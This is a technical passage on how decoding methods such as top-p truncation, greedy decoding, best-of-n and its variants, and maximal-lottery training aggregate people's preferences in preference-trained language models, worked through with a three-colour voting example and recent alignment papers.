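Decoders often discard the least likely tokens before they draw one. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability is at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Any text that needs a discarded token is no longer among the alternatives.

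If each colour is a single token, top-p sampling at 0.85 removes green from the policy with 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green, because red and blue together have 89%. The policy becomes 58% red and 42% blue. This satisfies strict Pareto efficiency, which no positive temperature can do, and leaves the ratio of red to blue unchanged. At p = 0.9, green keeps its full 11%.

Top-p sampling works like the electoral threshold in some parliaments, where a party below a certain share of the vote gets no seats. With two single-token answers, a uniform base policy and β = 1, a minority of 11% gets 11% of the outputs at p = 0.9, but a minority of 9% gets none. The minority's share of the outputs therefore jumps from zero to proportional when it crosses the threshold.

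The threshold applies to tokens, so the number of different first tokens an answer can begin with also matters. Suppose blue's 38% is divided equally among ten first tokens, while red and green have one each. Top-k sampling with k = 2 then removes blue, the Condorcet winner, and keeps red and green, even though everyone ranks green below red. The output is 82% red and 18% green.

Truncation keeps the more likely tokens, but a likely text need not have a high reward. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) found that sets of texts sampled from an aligned model with a higher average reward had a lower average likelihood under the model before alignment. The *sampling adaptor*, a rule such as top-p that modifies the next-token probabilities, determined the balance between reward and likelihood.

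### Does likelihood follow preference?

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so it favors the texts annotators prefer only if training has made those texts more likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* by measuring *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred text a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, four models scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

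Length explains part of this, because preferred texts tend to be longer and therefore less probable. After the researchers adjusted for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%. But length can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers estimated that the same base models, if trained perfectly, would typically score 93% to 99% even without the adjustment.

Several of these models came from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which, like IPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, its loss is

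−log σ( (1/β) · [log(π(w) / π_base(w)) − log(π(l) / π_base(l))] ).

The loss falls whenever training makes w more likely relative to l than it was under the base policy, even if l remains more likely. If the base policy writes "green" 18 times as often as "red" and β = 1, the loss on a comparison that red wins starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.054 before red becomes more likely than green. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum.

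Later models did better on some tests. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, applied DPO to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On held-out comparisons from the dataset family used in training, ranking accuracy was 65% and 70% for the base versions, and 79% and 82% for the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned from comparisons among their own answers. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between answers, average accuracy was only 53% to 56%. The models ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style. Their likelihoods seem to have depended much more on style than on substance. The paper's own training method raised the averages to between 56% and 59%, but at best it still ranked only about a quarter of the pairs correctly where the preferred answer had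 the worse style.

A low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that greedy decoding returns bad answers, because the test uses dataset texts that the model might never write. Chen, Malladi and colleagues also measured how often a judge preferred the model's own outputs. This win rate rose with ranking accuracy early in training but later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

DPO also tends to reduce the probability of both texts in a comparison, which *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to prevent. The lost probability has to go to other texts, which the annotators may never have seen. Greedy decoding could then return one of these unseen texts.

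The order in which a model generates tokens adds to the mismatch. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that the reward implied by direct alignment training gives every token equal weight, although early mistakes affect everything that follows. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing the probabilities of late tokens without changing the first token that greedy decoding picks.

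One remedy, from *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025), is to choose the token whose probability has grown by the largest factor since preference training began. The method excludes tokens whose current probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, because this factor is unreliable for rare tokens. In the example where the base policy writes "green" 90% of the time, training multiplies red's probability by 3.6 and green's by 0.76. The method returns red if the set fraction is 0.1, but at 0.3 it excludes red as too unlikely and returns green.

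Berdoz and colleagues compared this rule with greedy decoding of the same DPO models, using four models and six datasets. A separate reward model gave their rule the higher average score in every combination, and scored its answer higher in 60% to 99% of cases. The gains show how much learned preference greedy decoding can leave unused, at least as measured by a reward model. They don't show whose preferences that reward reflects. In the colour example, the rule still favours the Borda winner.

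### Why temperature zero can give different answers

Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, except when two tokens tie exactly for the highest probability. The software could then always choose the tied token listed first in the vocabulary, which is repeatable but violates neutrality, or it could choose at random.

In practice, the same prompt can give different texts even without an exact tie. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

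Language models add up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the way processors split up the additions depends partly on the size of the batch. A request can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how many other requests arrive with it. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, and every later token then depends on a different opening. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of processors, and the precision of the numbers, also changed the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

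Even rare reversals can affect a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one change. Many of these changes would affect only the wording. A change matters to the vote when two answers are almost tied at the token where they diverge, as in the cycle where all three colours have the same Borda score. The winner may then depend on how busy the server is, which makes the output random, with probabilities that nobody chose.

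Engineers can prevent this, but doing so slows processing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published code that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. With this code, the model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%.

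A lottery can also be reproducible. Software draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a *seed*, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the same seed gives the same draws if the model, the prompt and the numerical conditions are also the same. On a hosted model, the provider decides whether users can set the seed, the temperature or the truncation, and which values apply if they don't. Fixing the seed usually cannot remove differences caused by batching.

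## What rule does best-of-n follow?

Best-of-n uses the reward model to choose among n complete drafts. If the drafts are sampled at temperature one, which answers share an opening does not affect the result. The drafts can come from any policy, but most theoretical work assumes they come from the base policy, so that people's preferences affect the result only through the reward model's comparison of the drafts.

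### A vote on a random shortlist

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winning draft scores no higher than y only if all n drafts do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n drafts score strictly lower leaves

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a finite set of answers with distinct rewards. If several answers have the same reward, the formula gives their combined probability, and random tie-breaking divides it among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

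For the five people's colours, the reward ranks red first, blue second and green last. With a uniform base policy, the formula gives:

| Drafts (n) | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2 | 5/9 (56%) | 3/9 (33%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| 4 | 65/81 (80%) | 15/81 (19%) | 1/81 (1%) |
| 8 | 96% | 4% | 0.02% |

The case of two drafts is easy to check by counting the nine equally likely ordered pairs. Red wins the five pairs that include it, blue wins the three that include blue but not red, and green wins the one pair in which both drafts are green.

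Best-of-n is like an election with a randomly drawn ballot. The base policy draws n candidates, possibly with repeats, and the one placed highest in the ranking learned from annotators wins. An answer that the base policy never writes cannot win, however much people would like it. When n is large, the candidates almost always include the top-ranked answer, so best-of-n returns red, the Borda winner.

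### Only the order of the rewards matters

Changing the rewards for red, blue and green from 1.55, 1.24 and 0 to 100, 1 and 0 would leave the table the same, but it would substantially change a tilted policy.

In the simplest case, the base policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and n = 2. The model then returns the answer with the higher reward 75% of the time, since it fails to do so only when both drafts are the other answer. This rate is the same whether 51% or 99% of people prefer that answer, whereas sampling from the tilted policy at β = 1 would return it 51% or 99% of the time. The model returns the minority's answer the remaining 25% of the time, which is 25 times the proportional share of a 1% minority but only about half that of a 49% minority. With four drafts, it returns the minority's answer about 6% of the time, whatever the minority's size.

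Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that because best-of-n ignores the scale of the rewards, reward models should be measured differently. Developers rarely observe a true numerical reward, only comparisons, so Sriraman and Block judge a reward model by how often it orders two typical drafts correctly. That makes sense for predicting which draft a judge will prefer, but it is less convincing as a way to aggregate preferences. When people compare only two answers, the fitted gap between the rewards reflects the size of the majority, and best-of-n discards that information.

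Best-of-n also limits the probability of returning any answer y to at most n times y's base probability, because it can return y only if at least one draft is y. If the base policy writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, best-of-4 returns it at most 0.4% of the time, while a tilted policy could return it most of the time if the answer's reward were high enough. For best-of-n to return that answer in 95% of conversations, it would need about 3,000 drafts per conversation.

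One way to compare the two rules is to choose the β at which the tilted policy has moved as far from the base policy as best-of-n has, measured by KL divergence. With a uniform base policy, this gives:

| Rule | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Tilted policy, β ≈ 1.1 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Best-of-4 | 80% | 19% | 1.2% |
| Tilted policy, β ≈ 4.1 | 77% | 22% | 0.1% |

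Red's reward is slightly higher than blue's, and both are far higher than green's. The tilted policy depends on the size of these gaps, so it leaves blue a larger share and, at the higher β, almost eliminates green. No single β reproduces best-of-2 exactly, because matching red's lead over blue would take a β of about 1.7 and matching blue's lead over green would take about 0.9.

The two rules agree exactly only when the rewards of the drafts have a particular distribution. If no two drafts ever tie, best-of-n multiplies the base probability density of y by n · F(y)^(n−1), and the tilted policy multiplies it by a constant times exp(β r(y)). These are equal when

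F(y) = exp(β (r(y) − b) / (n − 1)),

where b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. At n = 2 and β = 1, it means that 37% of drafts score at least one point below the maximum, 14% at least two points below, and so on. Real rewards have no particular reason to follow this pattern.

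Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that the two rules become similar for long texts if each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text and the reward is a sum of local scores. The KL divergence between them, divided by the length of the text, then tends to zero. But the number of drafts has to grow exponentially with length. A text of 100 tokens with a KL budget of 0.1 per token would require about 22,000 drafts.

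In experiments, the choice between the two rules can make little difference to average quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting on pools of 8,192 responses per prompt and found that true reward grew with the number of training comparisons in the same way. However, an average over prompts can hide large differences in whose preferences win on any one prompt.

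### What happens to the axioms

Best-of-n violates Luce's version of independence. At n = 2, the ratio of red to blue is 5:3. If the model can no longer write "green" and the scores stay the same, the ratio becomes 3:1, because green no longer takes up places on the shortlist. The tilted policy at β = 1 would keep its ratio of 1.36. Removing a higher-ranked answer, however, doesn't change the ratio between the answers below it. Blue leads green by 3:1 at n = 2 whether or not the model can write "red".

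The voting-theory version fails too, and the effect is larger. If the developer removes green from the comparisons and refits the reward, blue moves into first place. The ratio of red to blue at n = 2 then goes from 5:3 to 1:3, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Monotonicity holds for an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit if the base policy and comparison set stay fixed, because added support can move an answer up the ranking but never down. The answer's probability rises if it overtakes another answer and otherwise stays the same. Many votes therefore have no effect. For example, blue's support can grow from 60% to 66% without changing how often the model returns any colour.

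When blue's support passes two thirds, the top two colours swap ranks. At n = 4, red falls from 80% to 19% and blue rises from 19% to 80%. Best-of-n is therefore a lottery that violates continuity. The jump grows with n, but it is already 22 percentage points at n = 2. A tilted policy at moderate β barely changes at that point.

How well best-of-n does on the Condorcet axiom depends on how the reward ranks the answers. The standard reward ranks red above blue, so best-of-n returns blue a third of the time with one or two drafts, and less often with each additional draft. A reward fitted to majority labels ranks blue first, and best-of-4 returns it 80% of the time. This satisfies Condorcet-top but not the strict axiom, because for any finite n the drafts may not include blue.

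An uneven base policy can delay this. If the Condorcet winner ranks first but the base policy writes it only 5% of the time, best-of-n returns it more than half the time only with 14 or more drafts.

### Escaping the base policy

Suppose again that the base policy writes "green" 90% of the time, and "red" and "blue" 5% each. Greedy decoding of this policy always returns green, and after training at β = 1 it still does. Best-of-n gives:

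| Drafts (n) | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 19% | 16% | 66% |
| 16 | 56% | 25% | 19% |
| 64 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

Red overtakes green at ten drafts because green wins only if every draft is green, and the probability of that falls by a tenth with each additional draft. The base policy affects how many drafts this takes, but it can't keep a dominated answer in first place once there are enough drafts.

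The same is true when people are split between two answers. At zero temperature and β = 1, an answer that the base policy writes 10% of the time needs more than 90% support to win. Under best-of-n, it needs only majority support and enough drafts to include it. Seven drafts include it at least once 52% of the time.

Strict Pareto efficiency still fails for any finite n, because the shortlist can consist entirely of dominated answers. However, with an unrestricted reward, a dominated answer never wins when an answer that everyone prefers to it is also on the shortlist. When good answers are rare, it takes many drafts to make a dominated answer unlikely to win. In the example with 98 poor answers out of 100, best-of-4 returns a poor one 92% of the time, as the tilted policy does at β = 1. Reducing that to 3% takes 174 drafts, or a β of about 5 for the tilted policy.

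Beirami and colleagues also study *rewind-and-repeat*, which keeps drawing drafts until one reaches a chosen reward threshold. This samples from the base policy restricted to answers above the threshold. If the threshold lies between the rewards of blue and green, the uneven base policy above gives 50% red, 50% blue and no green, and takes ten drafts on average. This satisfies strict Pareto efficiency and leaves the ratio of red to blue unchanged.

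However, rewind-and-repeat requires choosing a threshold, and it has no upper limit on the number of drafts. It also moves further from the base policy than best-of-n does for a given gain in reward ranking. With a uniform base policy and the same threshold, its output outranks a random base draft 67% of the time (counting ties as half) at a KL divergence of 0.41. The figures for best-of-3 are 72% and 0.38.

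### Paraphrases

Unlike lowering the temperature, best-of-n does not reduce an answer's total probability when the answer is split into many wordings. Suppose red has ten wordings with slightly different rewards, all above blue's. Each wording's probability is a difference between two values of F^n. When we add the ten differences, the intermediate values cancel and leave the probability that red would have with one wording. At n = 4, red still gets 80% in total, although its best wordings take more than their original share of it.

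This works only when the wordings are adjacent in the reward ranking. If half of red's probability goes to clumsy wordings that score below blue but above green, best-of-4 returns red 57% of the time and blue 42%. How a reward model scores style therefore affects which content best-of-n selects.

New wordings can also change the ranking if the developer adds them to the comparison set. In the earlier refits, adding a fourth phrasing of blue put blue ahead of red. A tilted policy would respond gradually to the small change in scores, but best-of-n swaps the two colours' ranks at once.

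### How far best-of-n moves, and how often it wins

Many papers state the distance between best-of-n and its base policy as a formula:

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see where it comes from, replace each draft's reward with its percentile u among all base drafts. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n percentiles has density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is

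log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since the average of log u under the winner's distribution is −1/n.

Beirami and colleagues showed that for a finite set of answers the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. With two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the base policy rarely writes the same answer twice among n drafts. It can greatly overestimate the divergence for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the base policy repeats the same few answers. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that the bound still holds when rewards tie or the set of answers is infinite.

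Mroueh also bounds how much best-of-n can change the probability of any group of answers relative to the base policy. The change is at most 25 percentage points with two drafts and 47 with four. Under best-of-2, then, no viewpoint's share of outputs can rise or fall by more than 25 points, whichever reward model is used.

The *win rate* is the probability that the best of n drafts has a higher reward than one fresh draft from the base policy, with ties counting as half. If ties never happen, all n + 1 drafts are equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound in general.

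For the colours with a uniform base policy, the exact values are:

| Drafts (n) | KL (bound) | Win rate by reward (bound) | People who prefer the result to a base draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 (0.19) | 65% (67%) | 57% |
| 4 | 0.56 (0.64) | 76% (80%) | 62% |
| 64 | 1.10 (3.17) | 83% (98%) | 63% |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen one of the five people prefers the returned colour to a base draft, again counting ties as half. It is much lower than the win rate by reward, in which red always beats blue even though only two of the five people prefer red. The theorems about win rates assume that the output with the higher reward is better, so when people disagree, a 76% win rate doesn't mean that 76% of them are better off.

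### Is this the best possible trade-off?

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Both best-of-n and RLHF reweight the same base policy, with higher weights for higher rewards, so a single optimisation problem covers them. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(c · Q(y)),

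where Q(y) is the reward percentile of y among base drafts and c sets the strength. It has the same form as the IPO lottery, except that the reward model's verdicts take the place of people's votes. Assuming continuous rewards, Gui and colleagues found that the win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows.

Best-of-n can have a nearly optimal win rate and still return answers with quite different probabilities from the optimal policy. Beirami and colleagues consider a base policy that writes the worst of three answers 30% of the time, the middle one 60% and the best one 10%. With four drafts, best-of-n returns them 1%, 65% and 34% of the time. The optimal policy with the same KL divergence returns them 4%, 55% and 41% of the time. The win rates are 71.7% for best-of-n and 72.4% for the optimal policy, but the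 optimal policy returns the worst answer about five times as often. Many people would choose best-of-n if everyone rejects that answer.

Measured by average reward instead of win rate, best-of-n can be clearly worse than a tilted policy with the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which three answers have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.145, while the tilted policy reaches 0.174. Best-of-2 falls short because it can at most double the probability of the rare answer, which is far better than the others. In this example, best-of-n needs about 50 drafts to get close to the optimum.

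Whether best-of-n is close to optimal therefore depends on whether the size of a reward gap is meaningful. If it is, best-of-n loses useful information by ignoring it. If only the order of rewards is meaningful, best-of-n is hard to improve on, and Sriraman and Block prove that it is statistically optimal for win rate when n is well chosen. They also find that n must not be too large, because a larger n increasingly selects answers that the reward model overrates.

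Generating n drafts for every reply takes a lot of compute, so Gui and colleagues also train a model to imitate best-of-n with a single draft, using the best and worst drafts from each batch. In a dialogue test with n = 8, the trained model had a high win rate, and its answers changed less in length than those from other training methods. Sampling a model trained this way at temperature one gives approximately the best-of-n distribution.

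### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* brings the reward gaps back. It draws n drafts and then picks one at random, choosing draft i with probability

exp(β r(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(β r(y_j)).

At β = 0, all drafts are equally likely to win, so the result is the base policy. As β grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If β stays fixed and n grows, the result approaches the tilted policy.

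*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 28 drafts at β = 1 but about 3,700 at β = 5. With few drafts and a large β, soft best-of-n behaves mostly like ordinary best-of-n.

The case of n = 2 and β = 1 has a simple interpretation as a vote. Soft best-of-2 picks draft y over draft z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), so the overall probability of returning y is

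2 · π_base(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

If the annotators compared answers drawn from the same base policy, the first-order condition of the Bradley–Terry fit makes the average on the right equal to y's Borda score, where comparing an answer to itself counts as a tie. The result is the same as drawing two answers and one person at random and returning the answer that person prefers. The fit is off by about 18 percentage points for every pair of colours, but these errors cancel.

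For the five people, this gives 42% red, 38% blue and 20% green. The lottery changes smoothly with every vote, so the rule is continuous again, but green's share is almost twice what it is under ordinary best-of-2. At n = 4 and β = 1, the shares are 47%, 39% and 14%, about halfway to the tilted policy's 51%, 38% and 11%.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, randomise the number of drafts instead. Their method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. If the rewards of base drafts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the winner's density at reward x is (μx + 1) · exp(μ(x − 1)), which is nearly an exponential tilt. For the same average reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy exceeds that of the optimal tilted policy by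 at most 0.007.

Replacing rewards with their percentiles makes them uniformly distributed, so Best-of-Poisson approximates the win-rate optimum of Gui and colleagues and still ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. With an average of four drafts, it gives 75% red, 20% blue and 5% green. Green gets a larger share than with exactly four drafts because the method sometimes draws only one or two. Khalaf and colleagues use both soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson to limit the damage when the reward model is wrong.

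### Drafts from a trained or cooled policy

A developer can also apply best-of-n to a model after preference training. The same formula holds, with F calculated from the policy that generates the drafts. The reward now counts twice, first in training, which uses the gaps between rewards, and then in selection, which uses their order. With a uniform base policy, training at β = 1 gives 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green, and then applying best-of-4 gives 94%, 6% and 0.01%. Blue, the majority's favourite, therefore gets much less from the combination than from training alone (38%) or from best-of-4 on the base policy (19%).

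When the base policy favours a bad answer, training helps by making better drafts more likely to be among those best-of-n chooses from. For the base policy that writes "green" 90% of the time, training at β = 1 reduces how often best-of-4 returns "green" from 66% to 22%.

Sampling the drafts at a lower temperature can undo this. The table shows how often the trained policy from that example returns green, assuming each colour is a single token.

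| Drafting temperature | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 64 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 69% | 22% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 98% | 91% | 68% |
| Limit at zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a low temperature nearly all the drafts are the same, so the reward model has nothing to choose between. As the temperature approaches zero, best-of-n becomes greedy decoding with n times the compute. Higher temperatures work well here because the model can write only three colours, whereas a real model at a temperature of 2 also writes a lot of nonsense.

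*CarBoN* (2025) measured this trade-off on mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. It tested a small Llama model at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, with up to 64 drafts. Lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy, but extra drafts added little at very low temperatures. Accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6.

The best temperature also depends on n, but only when it is chosen for a set of problems. On a single problem, the probability that at least one of n drafts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of a single draft. The temperature that maximises p is therefore best for any n. Across a set, the model solves the easy problems at almost any temperature as n grows, so further gains must come from the hard ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that the best temperature for the whole set rises as a result.

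In a more detailed study, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) usually drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. They counted a run as a success if any of its drafts was correct. The best mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of drafts. A single temperature chosen to suit the number of drafts recovered much of that gain.

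These results apply only partly to disputed questions. The probability that the shortlist includes the top-ranked answer is also 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a developer who tunes the temperature for accuracy makes the Borda winner win more reliably. That is the aim on a mathematics problem, but on a question that divides people it reduces the share of every other answer, including the Condorcet winner if it ranks second.

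### Comparing the drafts in pairs

A developer can replace the scores with a model that predicts which of two drafts people would prefer, and this can change the winner. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the drafts and compares the current winner with each new one in turn, while *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs a knockout tournament. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) compares every pair and returns the draft with the most wins, which is the Copeland rule applied to the shortlist. If the comparisons follow the majority, a Condorcet winner on the shortlist wins under all three methods. Blue is the Condorcet winner here, so with four drafts and a uniform base policy it gets 80% and red gets 19%. Scoring by reward reverses these percentages. When majority preferences form a cycle, the order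 of the matches can decide the winner under the first two methods. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) instead compute a maximal lottery over the drafts, which returns blue whenever it is on the shortlist and randomises when there is a cycle. Comparing every pair of 64 drafts takes 2,016 comparisons, whereas a reward model needs 64 scores.

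## What happens when a model was trained to be a lottery?

Lowering the temperature and choosing among n drafts both push a model towards a single answer. This is reasonable if the trained distribution is only a rough guide to which answer is best. Under some training methods, however, the probabilities are themselves the collective decision, so changing them during decoding also changes the decision.

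### Maximal lotteries

The best-studied target of this kind is the maximal lottery. In *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, Fishburn (1984) proposed using head-to-head votes to build a lottery that society likes at least as much as any other, and then drawing the winner from it.

Write m(x, y) for the *majority margin*, the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

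Σ p(x) · q(y) · m(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers all pairs of answers. It is enough to check this when q always returns the same answer, because any other q is an average of such cases.

For the five people's colours, the maximal lottery always returns blue, the Condorcet winner. It randomizes when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose five people rank three new answers. Two rank them a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and one ranks them b, c, a. Then a beats b by four votes to one, a margin of 0.6. b beats c and c beats a, each by three votes to two, a margin of 0.2, so whichever answer a rule picks, a majority prefers another.

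A lottery can avoid this. For no answer to beat it, its expected margin must be zero against each of the three:

- against a: 0.2 · p(c) − 0.6 · p(b) = 0
- against b: 0.6 · p(a) − 0.2 · p(c) = 0
- against c: 0.2 · p(b) − 0.2 · p(a) = 0

The solution is 20% a, 20% b and 60% c. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The Borda winner is a, with an average win rate of 60%, compared with 50% for c and 40% for b, yet c gets three times as much probability as a. An opponent who always answers a does very well against b, and only c beats a.

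Finding a maximal lottery is the same as solving a two-player game like rock-paper-scissors. A computer can do this quickly for a short list of answers using linear programming. But a language model could write too many texts for anyone to list all the margins, so developers have to approximate the lottery through training.

### Training a model towards the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy π that solves

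max over π, min over π′ of P(an answer from π is preferred to one from π′).

This probability is one half plus half the expected margin, so without a KL penalty the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the result to people who like two answers equally by counting each tie as half a win. If indifferent annotators choose at random, the recorded choices already split ties evenly on average. Annotators who tend to pick the first answer would skew this split, which is one reason to randomise the order.

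The method replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes both answers and predicts which one a random person would choose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests starting with a language model prompted to compare two answers, then training it further on human comparisons. Unlike a reward, a prediction about red and blue essentially does not depend on which other answers were in the comparison data, so changing how often annotators see green in the colour example would no longer change the winner.

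Training uses the preference model's output as the reward. In the Nash-MD version, the current policy competes against a geometric mixture of itself and the initial policy. When the algorithm can set each answer's probability directly, the policy converges to the regularised von Neumann winner.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model, using a prompt that asked for a favourite colour. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another by self-play, a Nash learning method, with 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. For the five people in the colour example, RLHF returned red with probability close to one, and self-play returned blue. When only red and blue were available, both methods returned blue.

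Their third population consisted of three people whose preferences formed a symmetric cycle. Self-play returned each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF always returned green, although the preferences favoured no colour. These are tiny synthetic problems, but they confirm that training can produce a lottery as well as a single winner.

### Axioms that no winner-naming rule combines

*Population consistency* requires that if two separate groups would each get the same lottery, the combined group gets it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. So if no answer beats a lottery in either group, none beats it in the combined group.

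*Composition consistency* concerns sets of similar answers that everyone ranks next to each other, even if people disagree about the order within the set. The rule must give the set the probability it would get as one answer, then divide that probability as if no other answers existed. If we add an exact paraphrase of c to the cycle, the two wordings of c share 60%, and a and b keep 20% each. Clone independence, which this literature calls *cloning consistency*, is weaker because it allows any division of probability within the set.

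Random dictatorship satisfies the weaker requirement but not the stronger one, composition consistency. Suppose a developer adds azure next to blue in the colour example. Of the three people whose favourite was blue, one now prefers azure, and both people whose favourite is red rank azure above blue. Random dictatorship gives 40% to red, 40% to blue and 20% to azure. Without red and green, it would give 60% to azure and 40% to blue, so composition consistency requires azure to get the larger part of their combined share. The maximal lottery always returns azure, which beats each of the other colours by at least three votes to two.

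Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that no rule without randomness satisfies both population and composition consistency. Under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only lottery rule that satisfies both. A second characterisation replaces composition consistency with cloning consistency and Condorcet consistency. Earlier theorists had identified population consistency as the defining property of Borda's rule, so Brandl and colleagues describe the result as one way to settle the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Their proof uses shares of an idealised population, and Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to finite electorates.

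Fishburn showed that maximal lotteries also satisfy strict Pareto efficiency, meaning they never select a dominated answer. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds agenda consistency, which concerns changes to the list of answers. For example, a maximal lottery stays maximal if we delete an answer it never returns.

Monotonicity is the exception. Kim and colleagues list maximal lotteries as violating it, and the cycle shows how. If one of the two people who rank the answers c, a, b had originally ranked them c, b, a, all three contests would have been three to two, and each answer would have had a probability of one third. When this person moves a above b, a's probability falls to 20%. Because a now beats b by a larger margin, the lottery shifts towards c, which beats a.

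Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* includes a table of eleven voting paradoxes that lists maximal lotteries as avoiding all of them, but with the monotonicity entry in brackets. Maximal lotteries do satisfy a limited version of monotonicity. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, and it keeps it after gaining support because it remains the Condorcet winner.

### What temperature does to the cycle

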